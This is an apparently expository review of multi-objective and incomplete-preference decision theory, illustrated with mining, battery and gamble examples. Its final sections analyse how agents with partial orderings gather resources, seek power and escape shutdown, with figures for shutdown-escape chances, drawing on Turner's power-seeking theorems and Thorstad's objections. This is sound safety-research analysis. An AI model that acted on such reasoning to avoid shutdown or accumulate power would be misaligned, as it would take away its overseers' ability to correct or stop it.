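The result also concerns expected returns, but a user may care about what happens in each run. Suppose the company makes an alloy from equal amounts of copper and tin, so its utility is the smaller of the two tonnages. It can apply this function to the expected return, or apply it to each possible return and average the utilities.

| Policy | Expected return | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
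|---|---|---|---|
| Copper site | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tin site | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

If the company runs many mines and pools the metal, the utility of the expected return is a good guide, and the company should toss coins. If it digs only once, a coin toss would leave it with one metal and no alloy, so it should choose the mixed site.

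A company that pools its metal still ends up at a point that also maximises some weighted sum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for long-run average costs. If the user always prefers to improve one objective when the others stay the same, the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal and mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

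But this company does not maximise expected utility, because it ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. An expected-utility maximiser values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, which is never higher than the utility of the best outcome. The company's ranking is complete but violates the independence axiom.

The company that digs once is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, even though it picks a policy that the coin toss dominates in expected returns. Its utility is not a weighted sum of tonnages. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) offers a way to restore the weighted sum by treating each event as an objective that scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the expected score is the event's probability. The company's expected utility is then a weighted sum of three probabilities, with weights of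 0 for ending up with only copper, 0 for only tin and 0.4 for some of each.

An example with two investments shows why expected return alone may not settle a choice. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, while the second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, but an investor who cannot afford to lose more than 15 would prefer the first. If losing 20 counts as a separate event, the investor can attach an extra penalty to it and still rank policies by a weighted sum of probabilities. Alternatively, the investor can set a maximum probability for that loss and rank every policy that exceeds it below every policy that does not. In general, no set of weights on the probabilities produces such a cut-off.

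### Priorities that no weights express

Suppose instead that the company cares about copper first and looks at tin only to break exact ties. This *lexicographic* ordering ranks every pair of returns, but no weighted sum reproduces it. If a tonne of copper has a weight of 1,000 and a tonne of tin a weight of 1, a company maximising the weighted sum would give up half a kilogram of copper for a tonne of tin, which a company with the lexicographic ordering would refuse. Raising the weight on copper reduces the amount it would give up, but never to zero.

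In a finite problem, a lexicographic agent may still make the same final choice as one that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. The lexicographic optimum is on the Pareto front, so if the agent can mix policies, some set of positive weights selects it. But how unequal the weights must be depends on the problem, and they would still rank some other policies differently from the lexicographic order.

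### Principals who disagree about the facts

So far everyone with a stake in the outcome has used the same probabilities. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch studied an agent that serves several principals with different beliefs as well as different utilities. He showed that for such an agent to be Pareto-optimal, it must change the weights it gives the principals as evidence arrives.

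Suppose the mining company has two owners, one who wants copper and one who wants tin. Before choosing a site, the company will see a geological survey. The copper owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the survey will find granite, and the tin owner thinks there is a 30% chance. They agree that the result has no bearing on the yields. They could agree to mine the copper site if the survey finds granite and the tin site otherwise. The copper owner then expects 0.9 tonnes of copper, and the tin owner expects 0.7 tonnes of tin. If they chose the site by a fair coin toss, each would expect 0.5 tonnes of the metal they want, so both prefer the plan.

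To see why the weights shift, write each owner's expected utility as a sum over survey results, in which each term is the probability the owner gives to the result times the utility the owner expects after it. In the weighted total of the two, whatever the company does after result o counts for owner i with weight

wᵢ × Pᵢ(o)

where wᵢ is the owner's starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that owner gave to o. If the owners start with equal weights, the ratio of copper owner to tin owner becomes 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1, after granite, and 0.1 to 0.7, or 1 to 7, otherwise. The owner who predicted the result better gains influence. If the owners had agreed on the probabilities, both weights would have changed by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed the same.

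A maximiser with fixed weights on copper and tin would face the same choice after either survey result, so it would have no reason to choose differently depending on the result. The company's plan still maximises one total, computed before the survey, but no fixed exchange rate between the metals explains its later choices.

An older method, which Roijers and colleagues attribute to White and Kim (1980), treats the weights as an agent's beliefs about which of several objectives is the true one. The weights never change, because nothing the agent observes bears on that question. In Critch's case, by contrast, they change just as such beliefs would under Bayes' rule, as if the survey were evidence about which owner to serve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers a related problem in which the objectives are a policy's returns under different models of the world. Using the usual weighted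 sum of these returns gives a "multi-model" process, and judging each policy by its lowest return gives a robust one.

### Is one reward enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether a single reward can account for intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in an environment. In their example, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff to stop others stealing them, all to keep its hunger low. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward based only on winning and losing, and discovered new opening sequences. They say little about multiple objectives, except that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them and that methods for special cases do not usually generalise.

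Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is the special case, a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums cannot express lexicographic priorities and miss solutions in parts of the front that curve inwards, such as the mixed site. The point about lexicographic priorities holds generally, but the one about inward curves holds only if the agent cannot mix policies or its users care about individual runs. Otherwise, a mixture of policies dominates the missed solutions.

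The argument about changing goals does not depend on the shape of the Pareto front. An agent that sees copper and tin separately can learn about tin while tin has almost no weight in its goal, and adapt almost at once when the price of tin rises, whereas an agent that sees only the total learns nothing about its parts. Seeing the metals separately helps the agent learn, but it may still maximise a single weighted sum at any given moment.

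They also appeal to biology. Hunger, thirst and social contact motivate animals separately, and the brain assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry, so the exchange rate between goals keeps changing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can depend on the state, which can include how hungry the animal is.

Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and ends up building tools, or even a corporation, to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligence uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They favour agents that keep several objectives separate, so that people can see which trade-off the agent made and adjust it. They concede that this would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.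 They also accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal reward signals, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives, but they consider it more practical to design them in.

The two papers partly address different claims. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Their own claim is that pursuing a suitable reward in a rich environment produces intelligent abilities. The formal objections count against the older claim, but an agent could still become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that leaves out much of what its designers want.

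### What a single reward cannot rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the dispute more precise by distinguishing a reward that makes a desired policy optimal from one that ranks all policies in the desired order. A reward of the first kind exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Silver and colleagues likewise say that a suitably chosen reward can in principle encode any behaviour.

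For example, a reward of 1 for visiting the mixed site makes the mixed site optimal. But the coin toss between copper and tin then scores 0, although its expected return is better on both metals. The reward puts the right choice first but gets much of the rest of the ranking wrong. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that training does find.

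They prove that a single Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce a ranking over several expected returns only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those returns. Informally, this is because the expected return of any such reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the desired ranking depends only on expected copper and tin, changes in behaviour that leave both unchanged must also leave the single reward's return unchanged. A linear function unaffected by all such changes is a weighted sum of copper and tin, plus at most a constant.

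Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four complete rankings of policies:

- Lexicographic priority.
- The policy's lowest return on any objective.
- The number of objectives on which the policy reaches a set threshold.
- The return on one objective, subject to another reaching a threshold.

No single Markov reward can reproduce any of them, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. A multi-objective learner can therefore have complete preferences without being equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups of people. Under certain conditions, if a group's preferences and those of its members all have utility functions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

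Some of these limits exist because the reward has to ignore history. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent that wants to maximise the smaller of two totals and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4), which brings its smaller total to 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings its smaller total to 5 instead of 4. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish these cases. Including past totals in the state solves this but makes the problem much larger. The company that digs once could therefore state its goal as a single reward. No amount of history in the state would let the company that pools its metal do the same, because a reward maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

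### The same learner in a different problem

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls weighted sums by far the most popular way to scalarise multi-objective problems. A learner trained on such a sum openly maximises a single utility, and a network that takes the weights as an input does the same for whatever weights the user enters. Even if a learner chooses in some other way, any policy it picks from the Pareto front also maximises some weighted sum, provided that it can mix policies, evaluates them only by expected returns and uses agreed probabilities. In that environment, it may behave just as extremely as an agent trained to maximise that sum.

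The weights may not carry over to another environment. Suppose the copper site becomes richer and now yields (2, 0), while the tin site still yields (0, 1). The company that pools its metal to make alloy used to visit the two sites equally often, which maximised a sum that weighted copper and tin equally. It now visits the copper site one time in three, for an expected return of (2/3, 2/3), which maximises a sum that weights tin twice as heavily as copper. An agent that kept equal weights would now visit the copper site every time.

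The alloy company has a complete ranking that explains the change, but a learner with only the Pareto ordering and a rule for picking from the front may not have one. Depending on the rule, it might keep visiting the tin site after the copper site improves, then choose copper in another problem with the same terms. An observer can always find weights that fit the learner's policy in one environment, but those weights do not predict its behaviour in the next.

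## How does an agent with incomplete preferences choose?

An agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose. For example, a learner that has only the Pareto ordering has to pick a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such agents. The rules often allow the same choices when there are few options but different choices when there are more, so two agents with identical preferences can behave differently if they follow different rules.

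### Preferences as unanimous agreement

In the representation by Dubra and colleagues, the agent has a set U of utility functions. For any two lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q exactly when Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where Eₚ(u) is the expected value of u under p. The agent strictly prefers p if at least one function also gives p more than q. It has a preferential gap if one function favours p and another favours q.

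Such a set exists exactly when the agent's preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and are continuous in a fairly strong sense. This continuity condition requires that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and every lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. The space of prizes must also be compact, as any finite set of prizes is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested that utility without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work it out.

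More than one set U can represent the same preferences. If every function in U favours p, so does any sum of them with non-negative weights, so adding such sums to U leaves the preferences unchanged. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from axioms that cover beliefs as well as tastes, and finds that preferences without completeness correspond to a convex set of functions. Adding completeness reduces the set to a single function.

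If we treat the two battery scores as utilities, the agent compares lotteries by their average scores. Its set of utilities contains capacity, lifespan and every weighted average of the two.

Maximising the single function that Aumann used finds a maximal option but may miss others. Comparing options on every function in U finds them all, as Dubra and colleagues point out, but does not determine which one the agent should take.

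### What the rules do with A, A+ and B

Suppose an agent can choose A at (8, 3), A+ at (9, 3) or B at (4, 7). A rule that accepts only an option at least as good as every other selects nothing, because A+ and B are incomparable. *Maximality* permits any option that is not worse than another, so it rules out A and permits both A+ and B.

A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best under some function in the set. For an agent with several probability distributions, this rule is called *E-admissibility*, which *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits to Isaac Levi. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) applies it to pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function, so it also covers uncertain tastes. A+ is best when the weight on capacity is above 4/9 and B is best when it is below, so this rule also permits A+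 and B.

The two rules give different results once the menu includes a fourth battery, D, which scores (6, 4). D is incomparable with each of the others, so maximality permits it. It scores higher than A+ only if w is below 1/4, and higher than B only if w is above 3/5. No weight meets both conditions, so D is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that maximality allows a different function for each rival to rank the option at least as high as that rival, while E-admissibility requires one function that ranks it at least as high as all of them.

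Like the mixed mining site, D does worse than a coin toss between A+ and B, which averages (6.5, 5). If the agent may toss coins, D is no longer maximal and the two rules agree. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that they agree on every menu of two options and on every convex menu. It also gives a similar example, in which a mixture of two decisions beats a third, and suggests that perhaps the third should not count as optimal. That seems right if the agent could have tossed the coin, but otherwise no available option beats D.

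The rule of choosing whatever is best under some function can also be too permissive, because zero weights cause the same problem as they did for copper and tin. If the menu contains only A and A+, the lifespan function ranks them equally, so the rule allows A even though the agent prefers A+. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) traces this problem to functions that do not reflect all of the agent's strict preferences. He gives conditions under which a compact set without such functions represents the agent's preferences. With that set, the rule selects exactly the maximal options from any convex menu. For the batteries, requiring some weight on both scores is enough.

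*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) introduces a rule called *strong maximality*. It eliminates every option that another option beats, then repeatedly eliminates any option tied with one already eliminated. There are no ties among the batteries, so it permits the same ones as maximality. Bradley proves that the two rules always agree when preferences are transitive.

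His argument for the new rule therefore depends on intransitive preferences. For example, a teacher might know only a range for each of three students' scores, and treat two students as tied if their ranges overlap.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is better at maths and equally good at English. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is better than the other at one subject, but does not rank Ann against Carol. Maximality permits choosing Ann or Carol, since no one ranks above either of them. Strong maximality eliminates Bob because he ranks below Ann, then eliminates Carol because she ties with Bob, so only Ann is left. Bradley thinks that if two options tie, either both should be permissible or neither should.

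The example is less convincing if Bob and Carol are not tied. If Carol's maths range rose to 86–96, the teacher would rank her above her former self but still level with Bob, which is the mark of a gap rather than a tie. If the teacher treated Bob and Carol as incomparable, both rules would permit Ann and Carol. The rule matters more when it is extended to sequences of decisions, as Dynamic Strong Maximality.

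### Keeping what one has

Under the *veto rule*, an agent leaves its present state only for one that is better on every utility function it holds. Read strictly, this would stop the agent from replacing A with A+, because the two have the same lifespan. In a milder version, a tie on one function does not block the move, and the agent moves whenever it prefers the new state. An agent that has A then switches to A+, and an agent that has B keeps it. An agent that starts with D keeps D unless someone offers it the coin toss between A+ and B.

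Truman Bewley developed the best-known rule of this kind in 1986 for agents with a set of probability distributions. Under the rule, described in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), the agent accepts a new alternative only if it has a higher expected value than the status quo under every distribution. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket pays $100 if it rains. The agent buys the ticket only below $40 and sells it only above $60. Two such agents who disagree about the weather will not bet with each other unless their ranges do not overlap, which may help explain why people disagree much more often than they bet.

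Bewley calls this pull towards the status quo *inertia* and treats it as an extra assumption. Inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Without it, the agent's choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. He therefore accepts that an observer who knows only the agent's preferences cannot predict its decisions.

An observer also needs to know what the agent counts as the status quo. In Bewley's main version, the status quo is the agent's existing plan, and the rule applies to options that the agent did not foresee. A manufacturer that builds A but has already planned to switch to B would go ahead with the switch, because it compares new offers with B.

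An agent that considers options only when they turn up can end up worse off. In one of Bewley's examples, a person will earn 3 or 5 units later, puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3, and can borrow now. If the person ignores the possibility of insurance, borrowing 2 units is a reasonable plan. If a seller then offers insurance, no amount of it is a clear improvement. But borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance if a seller appeared would have been better at every probability in the range. Bewley defends inertia in such cases by arguing that nobody can plan for everything.

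### Tossing a coin or asking someone else

An agent can also choose at random among the maximal options. It then takes A+ and B half the time each, or A+, B and D a third of the time each when D is on the menu. These chances depend on how the options are listed. If the manufacturer adds to the original menu a second battery that is almost identical to B but incomparable with it, the chance of A+ falls from a half to a third. Some designers also want random choice from agents that are neutral about when they are shut down.

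Evren lists randomness among the best-known effects of indecision and notes, following Mandler, that it can make choices look intransitive. Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair of the batteries A, A+ and B. It always takes A+ over A, but it takes A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time. If the two random choices are independent, an observer has a 1 in 4 chance of seeing a cycle, even though the agent's preferences don't contain one.

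The chances need not be equal. Evren describes a model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which an option becomes more attractive when it beats some third option that its rival does not beat. On the menu of A, A+ and B, this favours A+ over B, because A+ beats A and B does not. The agent never chooses A, but removing A from the menu could still change what it chooses.

Finally, the agent can defer to someone else, as when an engineer chooses from the results of a Pareto search. The agent still has to decide which options to pass on. An owner who needs a score of at least 4 on both objectives, and otherwise wants capacity, would choose D, but couldn't if the agent had dropped D because it was never best under any weighting. Maximality is therefore the safer filter when the other person's utility function may lie outside the agent's set.

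| Rule | Menu of A, A+ and B | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a best option | nothing | nothing |
| Maximality | A+ or B | A+, B or D |
| Best under some function | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| Strong maximality | A+ or B | A+, B or D |
| Veto rule, starting with A | A+ | A+ |
| Veto rule, starting with B | B | B |
| Random choice among maximal options | A+ or B, 1/2 each | A+, B or D, 1/3 each |
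| Deferring, with maximality as the filter | the other person's choice of A+ or B | the other person's choice of A+, B or D |

A single choice looks the same whether it reflects a preference, a tie or a gap. Bradley therefore objects to inferring complete preferences from the fact that an agent always chooses when it has to. Choices from several menus can distinguish a gap from a tie. An agent that is willing to take either A or B will stop taking A once it can also have A+, which it prefers to A. If A and B were tied, it would stop taking B as well. If it still sometimes takes B, it has a gap between A and B.

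### Two boxes and a dollar

All these rules start from the agent's preferences, but philosophers disagree about what its preferences between gambles should be when outcomes are incomparable. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, and still has none when either is made slightly better. Suppose a coin toss decides which item goes into the left box and which into the right, and then someone adds a dollar to the right box. The right box now holds either A+ or B+, where the plus stands for the added dollar.

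| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B+ | A+ |

Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening* because the agent cannot see inside the boxes. The right box gives the same chances of the same prizes as the left, plus a dollar. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent does not prefer what is in the right box, since it does not prefer B+ to A (heads) or A+ to B (tails).

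The case for the right box rests on *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good, and for at least one outcome it is more likely to. The agent should prefer the dominant gamble. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the principle with money. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it offers the same chances of larger sums, so anyone who likes money should prefer it.

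Under the opposing principle, *statewise maximality*, if in every state of the world it is rational not to prefer one gamble's outcome to another's, it is rational not to prefer the first gamble to the second. An agent may therefore have no preference for the right box. Under the veto rule, an agent with no such preference would keep the left box if it already held it. Over 100 rounds, this agent and one that always took the right box would each get about 50 of each prize, but the agent that took the right box would also collect $100.

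The multi-utility representation supports choosing the right box. Every function in the set assigns A+ at least as much utility as A, and B+ at least as much as B, so the right box never has a lower average. But this is weak evidence in the dispute, because the representation describes a gamble only by the probabilities of its outcomes, so it cannot capture the fact that A+ comes up when the other box holds B.

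### The case for looking at each state

The main argument for statewise maximality is that an agent may adopt now an attitude it is certain to have once it knows more. The agent knows that if it looked inside the boxes, it would not prefer the right-hand one, whatever it found. On this argument, it may therefore lack that preference now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent now, even though it knows that it will not be indifferent once it sees the coin. Similarly, someone who could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but betting may still be irrational. A defender of the argument has to explain why deference works for a lack of preference when it fails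 for these other attitudes.

Another defence, which they associate with Miriam Schoenfield, is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to. If the right box cannot produce an outcome the agent prefers to what is in the left box, nothing seems to be gained by choosing it. One way to develop this idea is to ignore the states in which the agent has no preference and let the others decide. But that leads to a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three gambles:

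- G1 gives A+, B and A.
- G2 gives A, A+ and B.
- G3 gives B, A and A+.

G1 is better than G2 in the first state, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes in the other two. In the same way, G2 is better than G3 in the second state and G3 is better than G1 in the third, so the agent would prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking at the reasons behind a preference instead. Suppose the prizes are careers, with law better paid and poetry more fulfilling. Both boxes give the same chances of fulfilment, and the right box gives the same chances of each salary with a dollar added. The right box is therefore better on pay and equal on fulfilment, although neither consideration settles how law compares with poetry.

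They give a similar example about jobs. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts should prefer the first job to the toss, even if they don't prefer it to either result of the toss. With battery D, the preference runs the other way, since the coin toss between A+ and B is preferred to D although neither A+ nor B is. The multi-utility representation is therefore incompatible with the view that a preference between gambles always requires a preference between some of their outcomes.

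### From poison to apples and oranges

In their direct argument, they try to derive the preference for the right box from uncontroversial cases. They assume that preferences are transitive and satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. They also assume that when one prize is at least as good as another in every respect, it doesn't matter which prize goes with which side of a fair coin. For example, an agent should be indifferent between getting an apple on heads and poison on tails, and getting poison on heads and an apple on tails.

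Suppose the agent has no preference between an apple and an orange, but both are better than poison in every respect. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

1. G1 and G2 have the same outcome in state 2 and swap apple and poison between the other states, so the agent is indifferent between them.
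2. G2 and G3 swap poison and orange, and G3 and G4 swap poison and apple, so the agent is indifferent in both cases.
3. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G1 and G4.
4. G1 and G4 have the same outcome in state 3. The agent must therefore also be indifferent between getting an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, and getting them the other way round.

The same reasoning applies to the boxes if we add a third box that holds B on heads and A on tails, without the dollar. The agent is indifferent between this box and the left one. The right box is better than the third in both states, so the agent prefers the right box to the third and, by transitivity, to the left.

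Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that their assumption about apples and poison resembles the conclusion. They reply that it covers only prizes the agent can fully compare, and that rejecting it would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. One might also object that an agent that knows how much better each fruit is than poison can compare the fruits after all. They answer that these differences need not lie on a single scale, so the agent may still be unable to compare the fruits.

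Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that the opposing view leads to intransitive preferences. Under the *Never Worse Principle*, if an option never does worse than its rival, an agent should not prefer the rival. Doody claims that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences that includes this principle will violate transitivity. For example, if the agent is indifferent between the left and third boxes and prefers the right box to the third, transitivity requires it to prefer the right box to the left, which the principle forbids. Doody accepts that a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own ranking, also threatens agents with incomplete preferences, but he considers the threat to intransitive agents more serious.

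An agent can avoid the contradiction by leaving the left and third boxes unranked, even though they offer the same chances of the same prizes. For example, it could rank one gamble above another only if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Such preferences are transitive and satisfy the Never Worse Principle. But the agent would give up a great deal, since it would no longer prefer the gamble that pays $4 or $2 to the one that pays $1 or $3.

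## Do optimisers with partial orderings act less aggressively?

An optimiser can be aggressive by often disturbing the state it finds, by producing extreme results that sacrifice nearly everything for one objective, or by gathering resources or resisting interference. An agent with preferential gaps rarely disturbs the status quo if it follows the veto rule. Under other rules, the gaps permit more extreme choices, and under any rule they do little to stop the agent from gathering resources that serve all its objectives.

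### How often a veto blocks a change

Suppose a random change is equally likely to improve or worsen each of an agent's k objectives, independently of the others. The chance that it improves all of them is 1/2ᵏ, as with random candidates in Pareto search. An agent that follows the veto rule therefore accepts 50% of such changes with one objective, 25% with two, about 3% with five and about 0.1% with ten. If gains and losses tend to be equally large, an agent that maximises the sum of five objectives accepts half of the changes, 16 times as many as an agent that applies the veto rule to the same five.

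The rule also limits the damage an agent can do, because no objective ever falls below its starting level if the agent predicts correctly. An agent at (50, 50), for example, won't move to (100, 0). But the rule gives little protection when the starting levels are low. An agent that starts at (0, 0) and doesn't let ties block a move can go straight to (100, 0).

An agent that almost never accepts a change may also be useless. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, discuss agents that judge each action by its worst effect on any objective. With enough objectives, every action may harm at least one, so the agent always chooses to do nothing. They call this "decision paralysis" and suggest that the agent should ask a person for help, but only when it has no other usable plan and a plain sum of the objectives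 would have favoured the action it rejected.

The arithmetic describes an agent that receives random proposals. The vetoes slow down such an agent much more than they slow down a good planner. If 1 in 32 changes passes five vetoes, a planner that examines 1,000 plans can expect to find about 31 that pass. If a plan helps four objectives but harms the fifth, the planner can also add a step that repairs the harm.

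### Wider gaps permit more extreme choices

In one investment example, the same gaps in preferences can make one agent more cautious and another more extreme. In *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022), an investor can hold two securities. Suppose one pays $1 if it rains and the other pays $1 if it stays dry. The investor starts with 100 of each, and so receives $100 either way. The price of a rain security is measured in dry securities.

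We assume the investor has a range of probabilities for rain and logarithmic utility, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. The table's second column gives the prices at which an investor who follows the veto rule makes no trade. The third column shows what an investor with no attachment to the status quo might hold when the price is 1.

| Chance of rain | Prices at which the investor keeps 100 of each | Rain securities the investor may choose to hold |
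|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 80 to 120 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.43 to 2.33 | 60 to 140 |

Karni and Vierø prove that both effects are general in their model. An investor whose preferences are more incomplete than another's, in beliefs as well as tastes, keeps any given portfolio over at least as wide a range of prices. The set of portfolios that the investor might choose is also at least as wide.

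Maximality has the same weakness when the outcomes are certain. None of the results (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) dominates another, so the rule permits all three. An agent that chooses among them at random gets an extreme result two times in three. Any option that maximises a sum of the objectives with positive weights is maximal, so the rule never excludes what an agent would do if it gave almost all the weight to one objective and a little to each of the others.

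### Resources serve most objectives at once

The figure of 1/2ᵏ depends on the objectives being independent. Money, energy and computing power help with most objectives, so a change that brings in more of them may satisfy every objective at once.

Suppose a change affects each of k objectives through the sum of a shared part and a separate part. All the parts are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. The agent accepts the change if every separate part exceeds minus the shared part. By symmetry, minus the shared part has the same distribution as the separate parts, so each of these k + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance of acceptance is therefore 1/(k + 1).

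| Objectives | Independent effects | Half shared | Half shared, and the shared part is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |

If the shared part is all that matters, the chance is 50% however many objectives there are.

The veto still works if taking resources makes the agent do worse on at least one objective. For example, an agent with ten objectives, one of which is to leave other people's property alone, would refuse to steal even if stealing helped with the other nine. It would have no reason to refuse if stealing helped with all ten. The number of objectives therefore matters less than whether the action sets back at least one of them.

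### Power-seeking without expected utility

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of when optimal agents tend to seek power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals. Suppose an agent can enter a small room, enter a larger room or shut down. Shutting down leads to one state that it can never leave, while each room leaves it with further options. If we take any reward function and swap the rewards between states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour a room as favour shutdown, because the rooms lead to more states that could have a high reward.

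This result concerns agents that choose optimally. Turner's doctoral thesis (2022) extends it to many other decision rules. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli cover optimal choice, random choice and choices that depend on learning. They require only that the rule be *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing a parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger set.

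In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a rule selects A if a parameter from 1 to 6 equals 1, and B otherwise, so five of the six settings produce B. The rule is retargetable because changing the parameter from 1 to any other number switches the choice from A to B. A rule that always selects A is not retargetable, because no parameter affects it. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that a retargetable rule leads to the larger set of outcomes for most parameter settings. An agent keeps more options by staying active than by shutting down, so agents that use retargetable rules tend to stay active.

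Incomplete preferences do not by themselves make an agent's choices insensitive to its goals. An agent that picks a maximal option still chooses differently when its utility functions change. The veto rule also depends on the utility functions, but it favours the status quo whatever they are.

The more options the agent has, the less likely this bias is to prevent it from escaping shutdown. Suppose the agent treats being shut down as the status quo and escapes only if some other outcome is better on every objective. If all the values are independent and random, the chance that no outcome beats shutdown is the expected share of non-dominated points, given by the same formula as for Pareto search.

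| Objectives | Chance of escape with 3 other outcomes | Chance of escape with 999 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 48% | 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 23% |

Having five objectives makes the agent fairly safe to shut down when few outcomes are available, but when there are many, the agent usually finds an alternative to shutdown that is better on all five.

The result also depends on what the agent counts as the status quo. If it treats its own continued operation as the status quo, the vetoes that protected the shutdown button instead block shutdown unless shutdown is better on every objective. For five independent objectives, the chance of this is 3%.

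### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that these theorems do not show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. He focuses on the 2021 result and expects many of his objections to apply to later versions, including Turner and Tadepalli's.

He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. This supports the case for agents with several objectives, provided some of them oppose the robbery.

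Thorstad then argues that the theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, while the wider argument needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could also improve its ability to achieve its goals for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this.

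In another objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep, and once it enters the network it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give us an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states alike, but that reply gives up the assumption that more states mean more chances of a high reward.

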